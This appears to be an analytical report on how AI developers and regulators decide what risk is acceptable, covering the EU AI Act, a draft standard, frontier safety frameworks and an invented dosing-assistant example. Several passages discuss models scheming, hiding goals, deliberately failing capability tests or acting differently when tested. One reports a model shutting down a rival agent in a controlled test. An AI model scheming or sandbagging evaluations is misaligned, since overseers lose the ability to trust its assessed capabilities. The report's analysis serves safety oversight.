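For general-purpose AI, it is often unclear what a system's risk should be compared with. Koessler and colleagues ask, for instance, whether the existing risk of cyberattacks should include the risk from AI systems already on the market. If it does, each company could excuse its recklessness by pointing to its competitors'. They also recommend stating the added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

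### Benefit and precaution

The hospital might instead accept the assistant because it does more good than harm. An upper limit on the probability of harm can be enough to apply this criterion. If the assistant prevents three deaths a year and causes at most one, it saves a net two lives a year even in the worst case.

Weighing a risk against its benefit requires an estimate of the benefit, which may be no more reliable than the estimate of the risk. Developers have an obvious reason to be optimistic about it. Maritime regulators tried to set a consistent standard by calculating how much economic benefit aviation produces for each death, then applying the ratio to shipping. They measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that this would work badly for AI, since revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. A total also doesn't show whether the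 people who benefit are the ones who are harmed, as when a drug saves three patients and poisons a fourth.

Under the precautionary principle, by contrast, one should avoid an action that might cause severe harm when the science is uncertain. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats the AI Act's outright bans, such as the one on social scoring, as applications of this principle. Applying the principle requires only a judgment of severity and a plausible way for the harm to happen, so it suits a developer who has only a severity ranking.

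If the precautionary principle applied to every possible harm, it would forbid almost everything, including doing nothing, because patients who die waiting for their drugs are also irreversibly harmed. The principle is more useful if it covers only harm that is both very large and impossible to undo. A single poisoning is irreversible for the patient, but the hospital can stop using the assistant afterwards, whereas nobody could recall a released pathogen. A moderate version of the principle might let the hospital use the assistant only for drugs whose overdoses doctors can treat with an antidote.

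### Where they disagree

The six criteria give different answers for the same assistant. The last column shows how each answer would change if the hospital somehow learned that the true rate was 0.05 in a million, a hundred times below the upper limit:

| Criterion | With an upper limit of 5 in a million | If the rate were known to be 0.05 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 1 in a million | Not yet | Accept |
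| As far as possible | Not until every workable safeguard is in place | Not until every workable safeguard is in place |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Accept with a second pharmacist | Accept with one pharmacist |
| No worse than existing prescribing | Not yet | Accept |
| Benefit outweighs risk | Accept | Accept |
| Precaution | Accept only for drugs with an antidote | Accept only for drugs with an antidote |

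The "as far as possible" and precaution criteria lead to the same result in both columns because they don't use the probability. The benefit criterion does use it, but the expected benefit is so large that the result is still the same in both columns. If the assistant were expected to prevent only one death every two years, the hospital would have to reject it under that criterion in the first column.

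If the company had no test results, the upper limit on the probability of harm would be 1, and every criterion that uses a probability would lead to rejection. Only the two criteria that ignore probability could still guide its decision, and neither would measure the remaining risk.

A company that could choose its criterion after seeing this table would probably choose benefit, though patients might prefer another. Combining several criteria makes it harder to pick whichever one gives the preferred answer. For instance, the hospital could set a ceiling on risk that no benefit can override, require ALARP below it, and only then ask whether the benefit justifies the remaining risk.

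### Should a limit decide?

Koessler and colleagues consider numerical limits the best criterion in principle, because such limits directly address the harm society cares about. Limits also allow a company to treat different dangers consistently, so it doesn't spend heavily on one while neglecting a larger one. But Koessler and colleagues don't think current estimates are good enough for a limit to decide whether a company may release a model, because there are few past incidents to learn from, and companies and governments each hold information the other lacks.

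They argue that risk limits should inform decisions without determining them. A company would first set a limit on risk, then use scenario models to work out what level of AI ability would push the risk above it. It would base most of its decisions on that level of ability, because abilities are easier to test than risks, but it could also compare risk estimates with the limit directly. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to run further tests, or tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to stop the release.

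This is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty: if the scenario model is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the level of ability derived from it will also be wrong. It helps that the company makes the estimate in advance, when outsiders have time to criticise it and no release date depends on the answer. But a limit that only informs decisions is easy to ignore, so its effect depends largely on what happens when it is exceeded.

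Since 2024, the debate has shifted towards producing estimates that could support a risk limit, as in SaferAI's scenario models and the proposal for thresholds based on Bayesian networks. Neither approach is ready for use in deciding whether a company may release a model.

### What Article 9 requires

EU law leaves the choice of criterion largely open. Paragraph 5 of *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable", but it sets no numerical threshold. Providers must also eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", add safeguards against risks they cannot eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training.

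These duties do not apply yet. The European Union adopted an amending law in 2026 under which Article 9 applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring and credit scoring. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

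The amending law did not change the wording of Article 9, but it may narrow where the article applies. The Commission can limit the article's requirements for products whose own safety rules protect people at least as well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements this covers. If the dose assistant counts as a high-risk medical device, its maker may therefore follow the medical device rules on some of these points. A system already on the market when the requirements take effect is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

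### The dispute over cost

The Commission's original proposal for the Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". It copied the phrase from the medical device regulation but left out the qualification that reducing a risk must not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that the requirement was unworkable and would encourage companies to stop reducing risks at an arbitrary point and hide their reasons, as some device makers had done. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which would have added reasonableness and the weighing of costs and benefits, and they wanted regulators and affected people to have a say in what was acceptable.

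The final text of Article 9 is a compromise. "Technically feasible" is softer than "as far as possible", but taken alone it still does not let a provider consider cost. The article also covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or information, and it calls for an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the requirements. Read literally, that limit on the risks covered could exclude a risk that nobody can reasonably reduce, which is presumably not what lawmakers wanted.

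Teichmann reads the article as a version of ALARP, in which providers must reduce risks until doing more would be grossly disproportionate. On this reading, a provider shouldn't release a system if even the best current safeguards leave an unacceptable risk. The interpretation is workable, but the Act doesn't mention gross disproportion, and the article Teichmann cites for it is about investment risk. Until courts or regulators settle the question, a company that rejects a safeguard because of its cost should record why, and shouldn't assume the explanation will be enough.

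Reasonableness also doesn't solve the problem of unknown probability. Fraser and Bello y Villarino draw on the law of negligence, which in a well-known American formula requires a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. (This version assumes that the precaution would prevent the harm entirely.) If P is unknown, a company can use the formula only in clear cases. A precaution that costs more than the highest plausible value of P × L isn't required, and one that costs less than the lowest plausible value is. For anything in between, the company has to decide how cautious to be.

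P and L are hardest to quantify for harm to people's rights, which is harder to count than poisonings at a hospital. Teichmann notes that the Act has no numerical threshold for how much bias or intrusion into privacy is acceptable.

### The draft European standard

Technical standards are meant to supply the details. If the EU formally recognises a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The standard for risk management is prEN 18228, a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

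CEN and CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to establish objective criteria for accepting risks, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971 takes the same approach for medical devices. The draft has separate processes for setting the criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. One annex covers the evidence behind the criteria, and another covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, which the draft counts as a form of harm.

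iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* reproduces a definition of acceptable risk as risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Under this definition, a company can't justify its criteria solely by its own willingness to accept a risk. The draft describes consultation, including with people the system affects, as useful when setting criteria.

The draft still defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Under a note, severity need not be a number, but the definition of risk has no matching note for probability and makes no exception for a probability that nobody can estimate. A provider that ranks hazards by severity alone would have to explain how its ranking satisfies a definition that also includes probability.

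The draft is not yet a European standard and may change. CEN and CENELEC submitted it to their national members for comment and a vote in May 2026, and iTeh Standards lists its expected publication date as 30 March 2027. In Germany, the public could comment from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Approval isn't certain. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that a related draft on quality management failed its vote after drawing 1,288 comments.

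To speed things up, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary measure that lets AI standards that pass the first vote skip the final one. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If this happens with prEN 18228, a weakness reviewers have already spotted could remain in the first edition.

### General-purpose models and safety margins

The Act places separate duties on makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Makers can show compliance by following the EU's July 2025 code of practice. The code asks them to set acceptance criteria for each large-scale danger, or "systemic risk", and to go ahead only if they find each risk and the overall risk acceptable. The criteria are normally tiers based on what a model can do. Companies may add estimates of risk but don't have to, which is close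 to the position of Koessler and colleagues.

The code accepts risk estimates expressed in words, but it requires a safety margin between the estimated risk and the acceptance limit. The margin must allow for the assessment being too optimistic, since the model may become more capable after testing, the tests may have missed some of its capabilities, or people may find ways around the safeguards.

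The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. A company that estimates risk numerically can base the margin on its past errors. If its forecasts have sometimes been 50 times too low and its limit is one in a million, it should accept a risk only if the estimate is below one in 50 million. But it should avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. The dose assistant's upper limit of one lethal draft in 10,000 already allows for chance in the test results, so any further margin should cover only what the test left out, such as new kinds of patients.

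When probability is rated in levels, a safety margin makes sense only if each level has a numerical range. Suppose each level covers probabilities ten times higher than the one below, and the limit is the top of level 3. A company that accepts nothing above level 2 then has a margin of at least a factor of ten. If the levels are only named "low", "moderate" and "high", nobody can tell whether they differ by a factor of two or a thousand, and a company could meet the requirement on paper by changing its estimate from "high" to "moderate".

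Koessler and colleagues recommend larger margins for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. This is a practical way to apply precaution without banning everything. It also gives a company a reason to investigate, since better evidence would justify a smaller margin.

### Judging all the risks together

Both Article 9 and the code require a judgement about overall risk, because many small risks can add up to a large one. If a company has an upper limit for each risk, it can add them:

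P(at least one harm) ≤ P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

This holds even if the risks are not independent. If the dose assistant could produce a lethal draft in 30 ways, each with a probability of at most one in a million, the overall probability is at most 30 in a million. Each risk could then meet a limit of one in a million while the product as a whole exceeded it.

Severity ranks can't be added like this. A company can count its catastrophic hazards, but the count doesn't show how likely any of them is, and adding a pharmacist won't change that.

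By reviewing the hazards together, the company can still check how many depend on the same safeguard. If the pharmacist is the main protection against 25 of the 30, one night without a pharmacist exposes patients to all 25 at once, which nobody would notice by reviewing the hazards individually. The company can also check whether a safeguard against one hazard makes another worse. If pharmacists have to look for 30 different problems in every draft, they may become less likely to spot each one.

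The company may also be able to measure the overall risk directly, without testing each hazard separately or knowing which is most likely. If it counts any lethal dose as a failure, whatever the cause, 29,956 clean drafts support an upper limit of one in 10,000 per draft at 95% confidence, as calculated earlier. That limit covers all 30 hazards together, along with any unlisted lethal errors, provided that the test drafts resemble real use and the checkers would recognise a lethal dose.

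Such a test misses harms that don't show up in a single draft. Nurses might gradually lose the habit of checking doses, or an attacker might plant a document in the hospital's folder next year. The company may have only severity ranks for these harms, so it should list them separately from the risks it has measured and say who decided to accept them and why. It can also make its acceptance conditional, for example by starting with one ward so that fewer patients are exposed if the decision is wrong.

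## How do frontier AI developers justify the risk they accept?

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have the same problem as the dose assistant's company on a much larger scale. They may release a product to millions of people at once, and there are no past cases to count for the harms that worry them most, such as a biological attack planned with AI. The leading developers therefore base release decisions on whether the model could contribute to such harm, rather than on an estimate of how likely the harm is.

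### The usual pattern

Twelve companies have published policies on catastrophic risk, often called frontier safety frameworks, and most of these work in roughly the same way.

OpenAI first picks the harms that would be worst. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it tracks an ability if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. These criteria account for likelihood mainly by requiring the danger to be plausible. Requiring it to be measurable stops the company from making promises it can't test, but also excludes dangers that nobody knows how to measure, however bad they might be. OpenAI also has research categories separate from the tracked ones.

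The company then works backwards from each harm to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it commits to added safeguards or a halt. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), analysts trace the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, and the threshold is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one. In a typical example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe.

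Next, the company tests the model. Since a model can improve between tests, DeepMind also sets lower "alert thresholds", which prompt a closer look. If the analysts conclude that the model is still far from the main threshold and the risk is acceptable, DeepMind may update the alert threshold. That makes sense if the original was too low, but it also lets the company change the alert threshold after a model has reached it.

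A model that reaches the main threshold needs safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, checks on who may use the model, and protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The nonprofit evaluator METR found that eight of the twelve policies include conditions for halting development plans.

### What each company will accept

OpenAI still uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the oldest of the three leading frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The table's wording on acceptable risk comes from OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

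| Company | Version | Condition for accepting a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | The company explains whether risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" |
| OpenAI | 2, 15 April 2025 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | The added likelihood of harm "has been reduced to an acceptable level" |

DeepMind's condition is circular, since it makes a risk acceptable once the company has reduced it to an acceptable level. The framework lists what its assessors may consider: how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other companies' models can already do. It doesn't specify how much each factor should count. Its threshold for biological and similar weapons refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected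 harm is probability multiplied by severity, so the threshold depends on the unknown probability, which the definition gives no way to find.

OpenAI's framework leaves a similar gap with the word "sufficiently." *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the framework is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards don't state a level of assurance. A filter that stops 90% of attacks and one that stops 99.9% might both count as sufficient.

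Anthropic's original commitment to limit catastrophic risk was stronger than its current one, and the research organisation GovAI traces the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, defined safeguards meant to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced this commitment with a weighing of risks and benefits. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on several developers. It says that if the careful ones paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

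Anthropic still recommends a stricter rule for the whole industry, under which a developer must make "a strong argument" that its model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. It commits to following that rule itself, delaying models if necessary, when it has clear evidence that it leads in highly capable models. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments, it promises to match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk. It would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi credits the company with admitting the change openly but argues that it broke promises that people had relied on.

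### What is lost when ability replaces likelihood

Wisakanto and colleagues' formula for misuse multiplies the chances that a model has an ability, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. A threshold test covers only the first factor. If the model lacks the ability, the product is zero, and the company doesn't need to know how many people want to build a weapon or how skilled they are. This makes the approach attractive before release, when nobody knows the other two factors.

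Once the model has the ability, the first factor is 1 and the other two are as uncertain as before. A safeguard such as a filter that blocks 99% of requests for help with weapons leaves that ability intact, so the model stays above the threshold, just as a lethal overdose stayed at "catastrophic" after the pharmacist's check. The company needs other evidence to show that the filter has reduced the risk.

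A model below the threshold may also be riskier than one above it. Suppose model A slightly improves an attacker's chance of success, from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, and 5,000 people try to use it that way. It adds half a successful attack on average. Model B gives an attacker a one in ten chance, but its developer offers it only to a few vetted laboratories, where the chance that anyone attempts an attack is one in 1,000. It adds 0.0001 of an attack. Model B crosses the threshold and model A may not, although A adds 5,000 times as much risk. (The figures are invented, and the true ones could point the other way.)

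DeepMind's assessors consider the scale of a release, but mainly after a model has reached a threshold. Under the framework, they deem the risk acceptable if the model has reached none, because it shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. The company narrowed this gap in April 2026 by adding "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These levels cover only some dangers so far.

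When companies set thresholds, they also choose which harms to leave out. A company that watches for weapons, cyberattacks and runaway AI research can overlook a danger that involves none of these. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

### The inability argument

If a model stays below a threshold, its developer can make what safety researchers call an inability argument. It has two premises:

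1. To cause this harm, a model needs a certain ability.
2. This model lacks that ability.

If both are true, the model can't cause the harm, however many people try and however badly the safeguards work.

Google DeepMind made such an argument in 2025 about the risk of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it could hide its actions as skillfully as the most skilled humans and understood its own situation well enough to know what to hide. The company cited tests on simpler tasks as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

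An argument like this swaps the unknown probability of harm for a doubt about the premises, which may be easier to discuss. Suppose the analysts are 90% confident of the first premise and 95% confident of the second. The chance that at least one is false could then be as high as

0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15

This 15% is the chance that the argument offers no protection. It is not the probability of harm, because a model that has the abilities may never use them. Whether a 15% chance is tolerable depends on what would happen if the argument failed.

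A system's criticality determines how rigorous its safety case must be. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that DeepMind had provided no criticality analysis, though the six reviewers had only limited contact with the company and it may have done one internally. They assessed criticality themselves using the car industry's ratings for severity, exposure and controllability. They rated severity high because the safety case concerned severe harm. Exposure could also be high if staff across Google used the model on products such as Search and Android, and controllability was uncertain because a scheming model might get around oversight. The reviewers concluded that criticality was probably high, which would call for much stronger evidence than a low-stakes system needs.

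The second premise is usually easier to test, but a model can fail a test and still have the ability. If a model fails 300 independent tasks out of 300, its success rate on tasks of that kind is probably below one in a hundred. That limit applies only to the prompts, tools and computing time the testers used, and someone with a better method may later succeed with the same model. DeepMind tries to allow for this by testing models with the tools and extra computing power that real users are likely to have.

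A model could also do badly on tests on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and may be aware more often that they are being tested. Unlike a fault in a medical device, a model may behave differently when it is being tested, and if it does, running more of the same tests won't help much.

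Even a sound inability argument stops holding as models improve. Anthropic allows for this in its recommendations on misaligned models, whose goals differ from what their developers intended. While the risk is "merely plausible", the case for safety may be simple and rely heavily on what the model can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to also monitor models, restrict what they can access, and provide evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage.

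### Assuming that misuse will happen

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on monitoring or filters, because anyone can download the model, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and run it where the developer can't see. Before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI therefore assumed that someone would misuse them and measured how much that person could achieve. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the test.

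The researchers acted as attackers might and retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden text. They then compared the retrained versions with other models.

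The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which it requires safeguards before release. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available to the public, but it didn't substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI's test assumed that somebody would retrain the model for harm, so the company didn't need to estimate how likely that was. This resembles setting an unknown probability to 1. Unlike a severity ranking, the approach still involves measuring how much the model would help that person cause harm. It is also more demanding than testing the model as released, which would mostly have shown how often the model refused.

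The result is a true worst case only if no attacker does better than OpenAI's researchers. That was probably a safe assumption in 2025, since few attackers had comparable skill or computing power. But nobody can recall published weights, and an attacker several years later may have training methods and tools that didn't exist when OpenAI ran the test, so the company would need to allow generously for such progress.

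The comparison with o3 also depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly. If the tests behind that rating missed an ability, the conclusion about gpt-oss could be wrong too. The training covered two fields, so it provides little evidence about other risks, such as large-scale manipulation. The test also leaves out the number of attackers, so the result would be the same whether ten people or 10,000 planned to misuse the model.

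When developers judge a release against models that are already public, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose each new open model is 10% more useful to an attacker than the best one before it. Every company can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the best model is about 2.6 times (1.1^10) as useful to an attacker as the best model at the start. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. DeepMind's framework permits this comparison for misuse, and Anthropic's permits it with extra conditions. If the comparison plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

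### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 report covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model used inside the company. According to the Japanese news site ITmedia (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", partly because of how the models behaved in controlled tests. In one experiment where several AI agents competed for resources, Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

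The report bases its conclusion on a chain of claims, each rated in words. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned across its behaviour without Anthropic noticing. Four kinds of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training these models received, and tests of the models themselves. On its own, each supports at most "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely".

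Several moderate pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion if they are independent. If the odds that a model is misaligned start out even, and each piece of evidence alone would lower the probability to 20%, then each piece divides the odds by four. Four independent pieces would lower the odds to 1 to 256, a probability of about 0.4%. But if a model could pass the tests by hiding its goals, earlier models could have done the same, so the test results and the evidence from earlier models would share a weakness. If all four pieces amount to the same evidence, the probability stays at 20%.

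In October 2026, METR staff published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

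The two conclusions are compatible, because a reviewer can believe that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe while finding little proof that it wouldn't try. But if limited ability is the main reason the risk is low, the risk would be low even without most of the safeguards. The finding therefore supports accepting these models, but it is weak evidence that the same safeguards would be enough for more capable ones.

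The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during the company's review.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from automated research, which could speed up AI progress and bring other dangers sooner. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. In November, with much greater access to internal data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning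 threshold.

This disagreement matters because the case for capability thresholds is that abilities are easier to judge than risks. Anthropic's main threshold for automated research is more precise than most. One way to meet it is for AI to make two years' normal progress in one year, plausibly because of automation. If progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 each year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. Someone still has to decide what the normal rate would have been and how much of the increase is due to AI. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026 and acknowledges that it has been hard to put into practice.

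### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published their reasoning and suggested improvements for each of the 780 scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept in terms of probability and severity. Without such a definition, a company sets its tolerance implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders can't easily see whether it has become less strict.

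Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerance. A company could therefore greatly improve its governance by copying its competitors, but it would find much less to copy when deciding how much risk to accept.

The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it or whether it works. They also involve judgement, and one of the scorers had helped to develop the scheme that the criteria follow, so companies with a different but reasonable approach might score badly. The scores predate the current Anthropic and DeepMind frameworks, but neither framework gives a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe, so the finding on risk tolerance probably still holds for both.

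### Safety cases written at the end

DeepMind requires a safety case when a model reaches one of its critical thresholds. Supporters of safety cases point to their long use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier AI developers use the term but leave out most of the method.

In the older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. They record how they identified each hazard and what they changed as a result. Feakins and colleagues find that frontier AI developers mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to deploy because tests found nothing unacceptable. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development rather than because test aircraft didn't crash.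 If AI developers leave out the methods that made safety cases work in other industries, they can't cite those industries' success as a reason to trust their own safety cases.

For a frontier model, a fuller safety case might include the developer's reasons for removing certain biology papers from the training data, or for rejecting a design that would have made the model's reasoning harder to read. It would also cover the organisation, including who could stop a release.

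Feakins and colleagues are right that late testing alone is weak evidence, especially if models can recognise tests. But the comparison with engines is limited, because engineers can calculate how a thicker blade will respond to a bird strike, while nobody can calculate what knowledge a model will lose if a thousand papers are missing from its training data. A record of careful decisions would therefore prove less about a language model than about an engine. DeepMind's framework already provides for updating safety cases after release, which answers part of the criticism. Ziosi and colleagues similarly find that, across frontier AI, new safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it.

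### Why the companies avoid numerical limits

Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind directly explains in its framework why it sets no numerical limit on risk. But both explain why they keep their criteria flexible, and their reasons would apply to numerical limits too.

One reason is that the science is immature. DeepMind warns that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic considers it too early to specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards the model will then need. In 2024 the company dropped a fixed sixfold buffer from its testing rules because it couldn't predict the right size with confidence.

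This is a good reason not to let an unreliable estimate determine whether a model is released, and Koessler and colleagues give much the same advice. But it is a weaker reason for having no target. Aviation regulators set a target even though no feasible amount of testing could confirm that software meets it. Uncertainty about a buffer is also a reason to make it wide, and the EU's code of practice requires a safety margin because of such uncertainty.

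The companies also value flexibility. Anthropic found that lists of controls written for future models were too rigid, and DeepMind wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Fixed rules can go out of date within months, but flexible ones are hard for outsiders to enforce. Anthropic recognises this problem, noting that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment, and would prefer outside bodies to judge whether each developer's argument is adequate. According to Zvi's summary of Anthropic's review of its earlier policy, the thresholds hadn't produced agreement about how much risk models pose, especially in biology.

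Anthropic's remaining reason is that one company can't control the risk from all the others. This is a serious argument against promising to pause alone, but a company could still publish an estimate of the risk. Anthropic already promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little compared with competitors' models. Suppose it believed that a release added a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and went ahead because a rival's model added one in 1,000. If it published both figures with their ranges, instead of just calling the first risk "low" and the second "higher", other people could dispute the estimates or decide that one in 10,000 was too high whatever the rival did.

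## How can a first acceptance be limited and revised as evidence arrives?

A company that can't show its product is safe enough for everyone may still be able to show that it is safe enough for a few people for a short time. It can then accept the risk provisionally, for a stated amount of use, until a stated date, and on conditions that would make it reconsider. This works because expected harm grows with use:

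expected severe harms = number of uses × probability of failure per use × probability of severe harm if it fails

If the first factor is small, a loose upper limit on the second may be good enough, but the same limit may be far too weak to justify a general release.

### An invented dosing case

This case uses invented figures, which replace the earlier ones for the dose assistant. The company has a working prototype that suggests doses, but it has no patients yet and no idea how often the prototype will suggest a dangerous dose.

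The company knows that a wrong dose can kill, so it first records the hazard as "catastrophic" and leaves the unknown likelihood blank. It then redesigns the assistant to refuse to handle the ten drugs that kill most easily in overdose. This removes those drugs from the list of hazards, but the remaining hazard is still "catastrophic" because other drugs can also kill.

Next, the company adds an independent dose check, a conventional program that blocks any dose outside the hospital's approved range for the patient's age, weight and kidney function. A different team writes the program, and it doesn't use the language model, so the check and the model are less likely to make the same mistake. The severity rank again stays the same. The company still records both changes, because its test results will apply only to a product that includes them.

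It then tests the assistant and the dose check together on 3,000 past prescriptions, chosen at random from wards like the one in the planned pilot. Pharmacists compare each suggested dose with the correct one. A trial fails if a wrong dose gets past the check, and none of the 3,000 trials fails. By the zero-failure rule, the failure rate is below 0.001 per use at 95% confidence, and no patient has been put at risk.

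The company also needs an upper limit on the share of failures that would cause severe harm. The hospital has records of 2,000 wrong doses of the same drugs that reached patients, and 80 of them (4%) caused severe harm. Allowing for chance, the share could be as high as almost 5%, so the company sets the limit at 5%. Staff probably report harmless errors less often than harmful ones, in which case the true share is lower. But the limit assumes that the assistant's wrong doses are no more dangerous than people's, and the company can't confirm that from the records.

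For a pilot of 500 uses, the upper limit on expected severe harms is

500 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.025

or one severe harm in 40 such pilots. For a release of one million uses, the same evidence gives

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50

To keep the larger release within 0.025, the company would have to show that the failure rate is below one in two million, which would take about six million trials without a failure. Each of the two limits holds at 95% confidence, so the company can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

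By this method, the company needs six clean trials for every use it wants to allow. If pharmacists check all 500 pilot uses and find them all clean, the company has 3,500 clean results in total, enough to allow 583 more uses. Each stage can be one-sixth larger than the last, so reaching a stage of a million uses would take about 50 stages. The limits for those stages would add up to about 1.25 severe harms, so the company needs a limit for all the stages together as well as one for each.

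### The acceptance record

Before the pilot starts, the company should write down what it is accepting and why. For the invented case, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Wrong dose reaches a patient; severity "catastrophic", before and after safeguards |
| Claim | At most 0.025 expected severe harms during the pilot |
| Evidence | 3,000 clean trials of version 1.0 with the dose check on; records of 2,000 earlier wrong doses |
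| Assumptions | Pilot patients resemble those in the trials; pharmacists recognise every wrong dose; the assistant's errors are no more dangerous than people's |
| Limit on use | 500 suggestions, for adults on one ward, excluding the ten drugs |
| Owner | The hospital's medical director, who can stop the pilot without asking the company |
| Expiry | After 500 suggestions or 90 days, whichever comes first |
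| Events that reopen the decision | A wrong dose gets past the check; anyone changes the model, its instructions, the check or the drug list; the check is off for any period; the mix of patients changes; a similar product harms someone |

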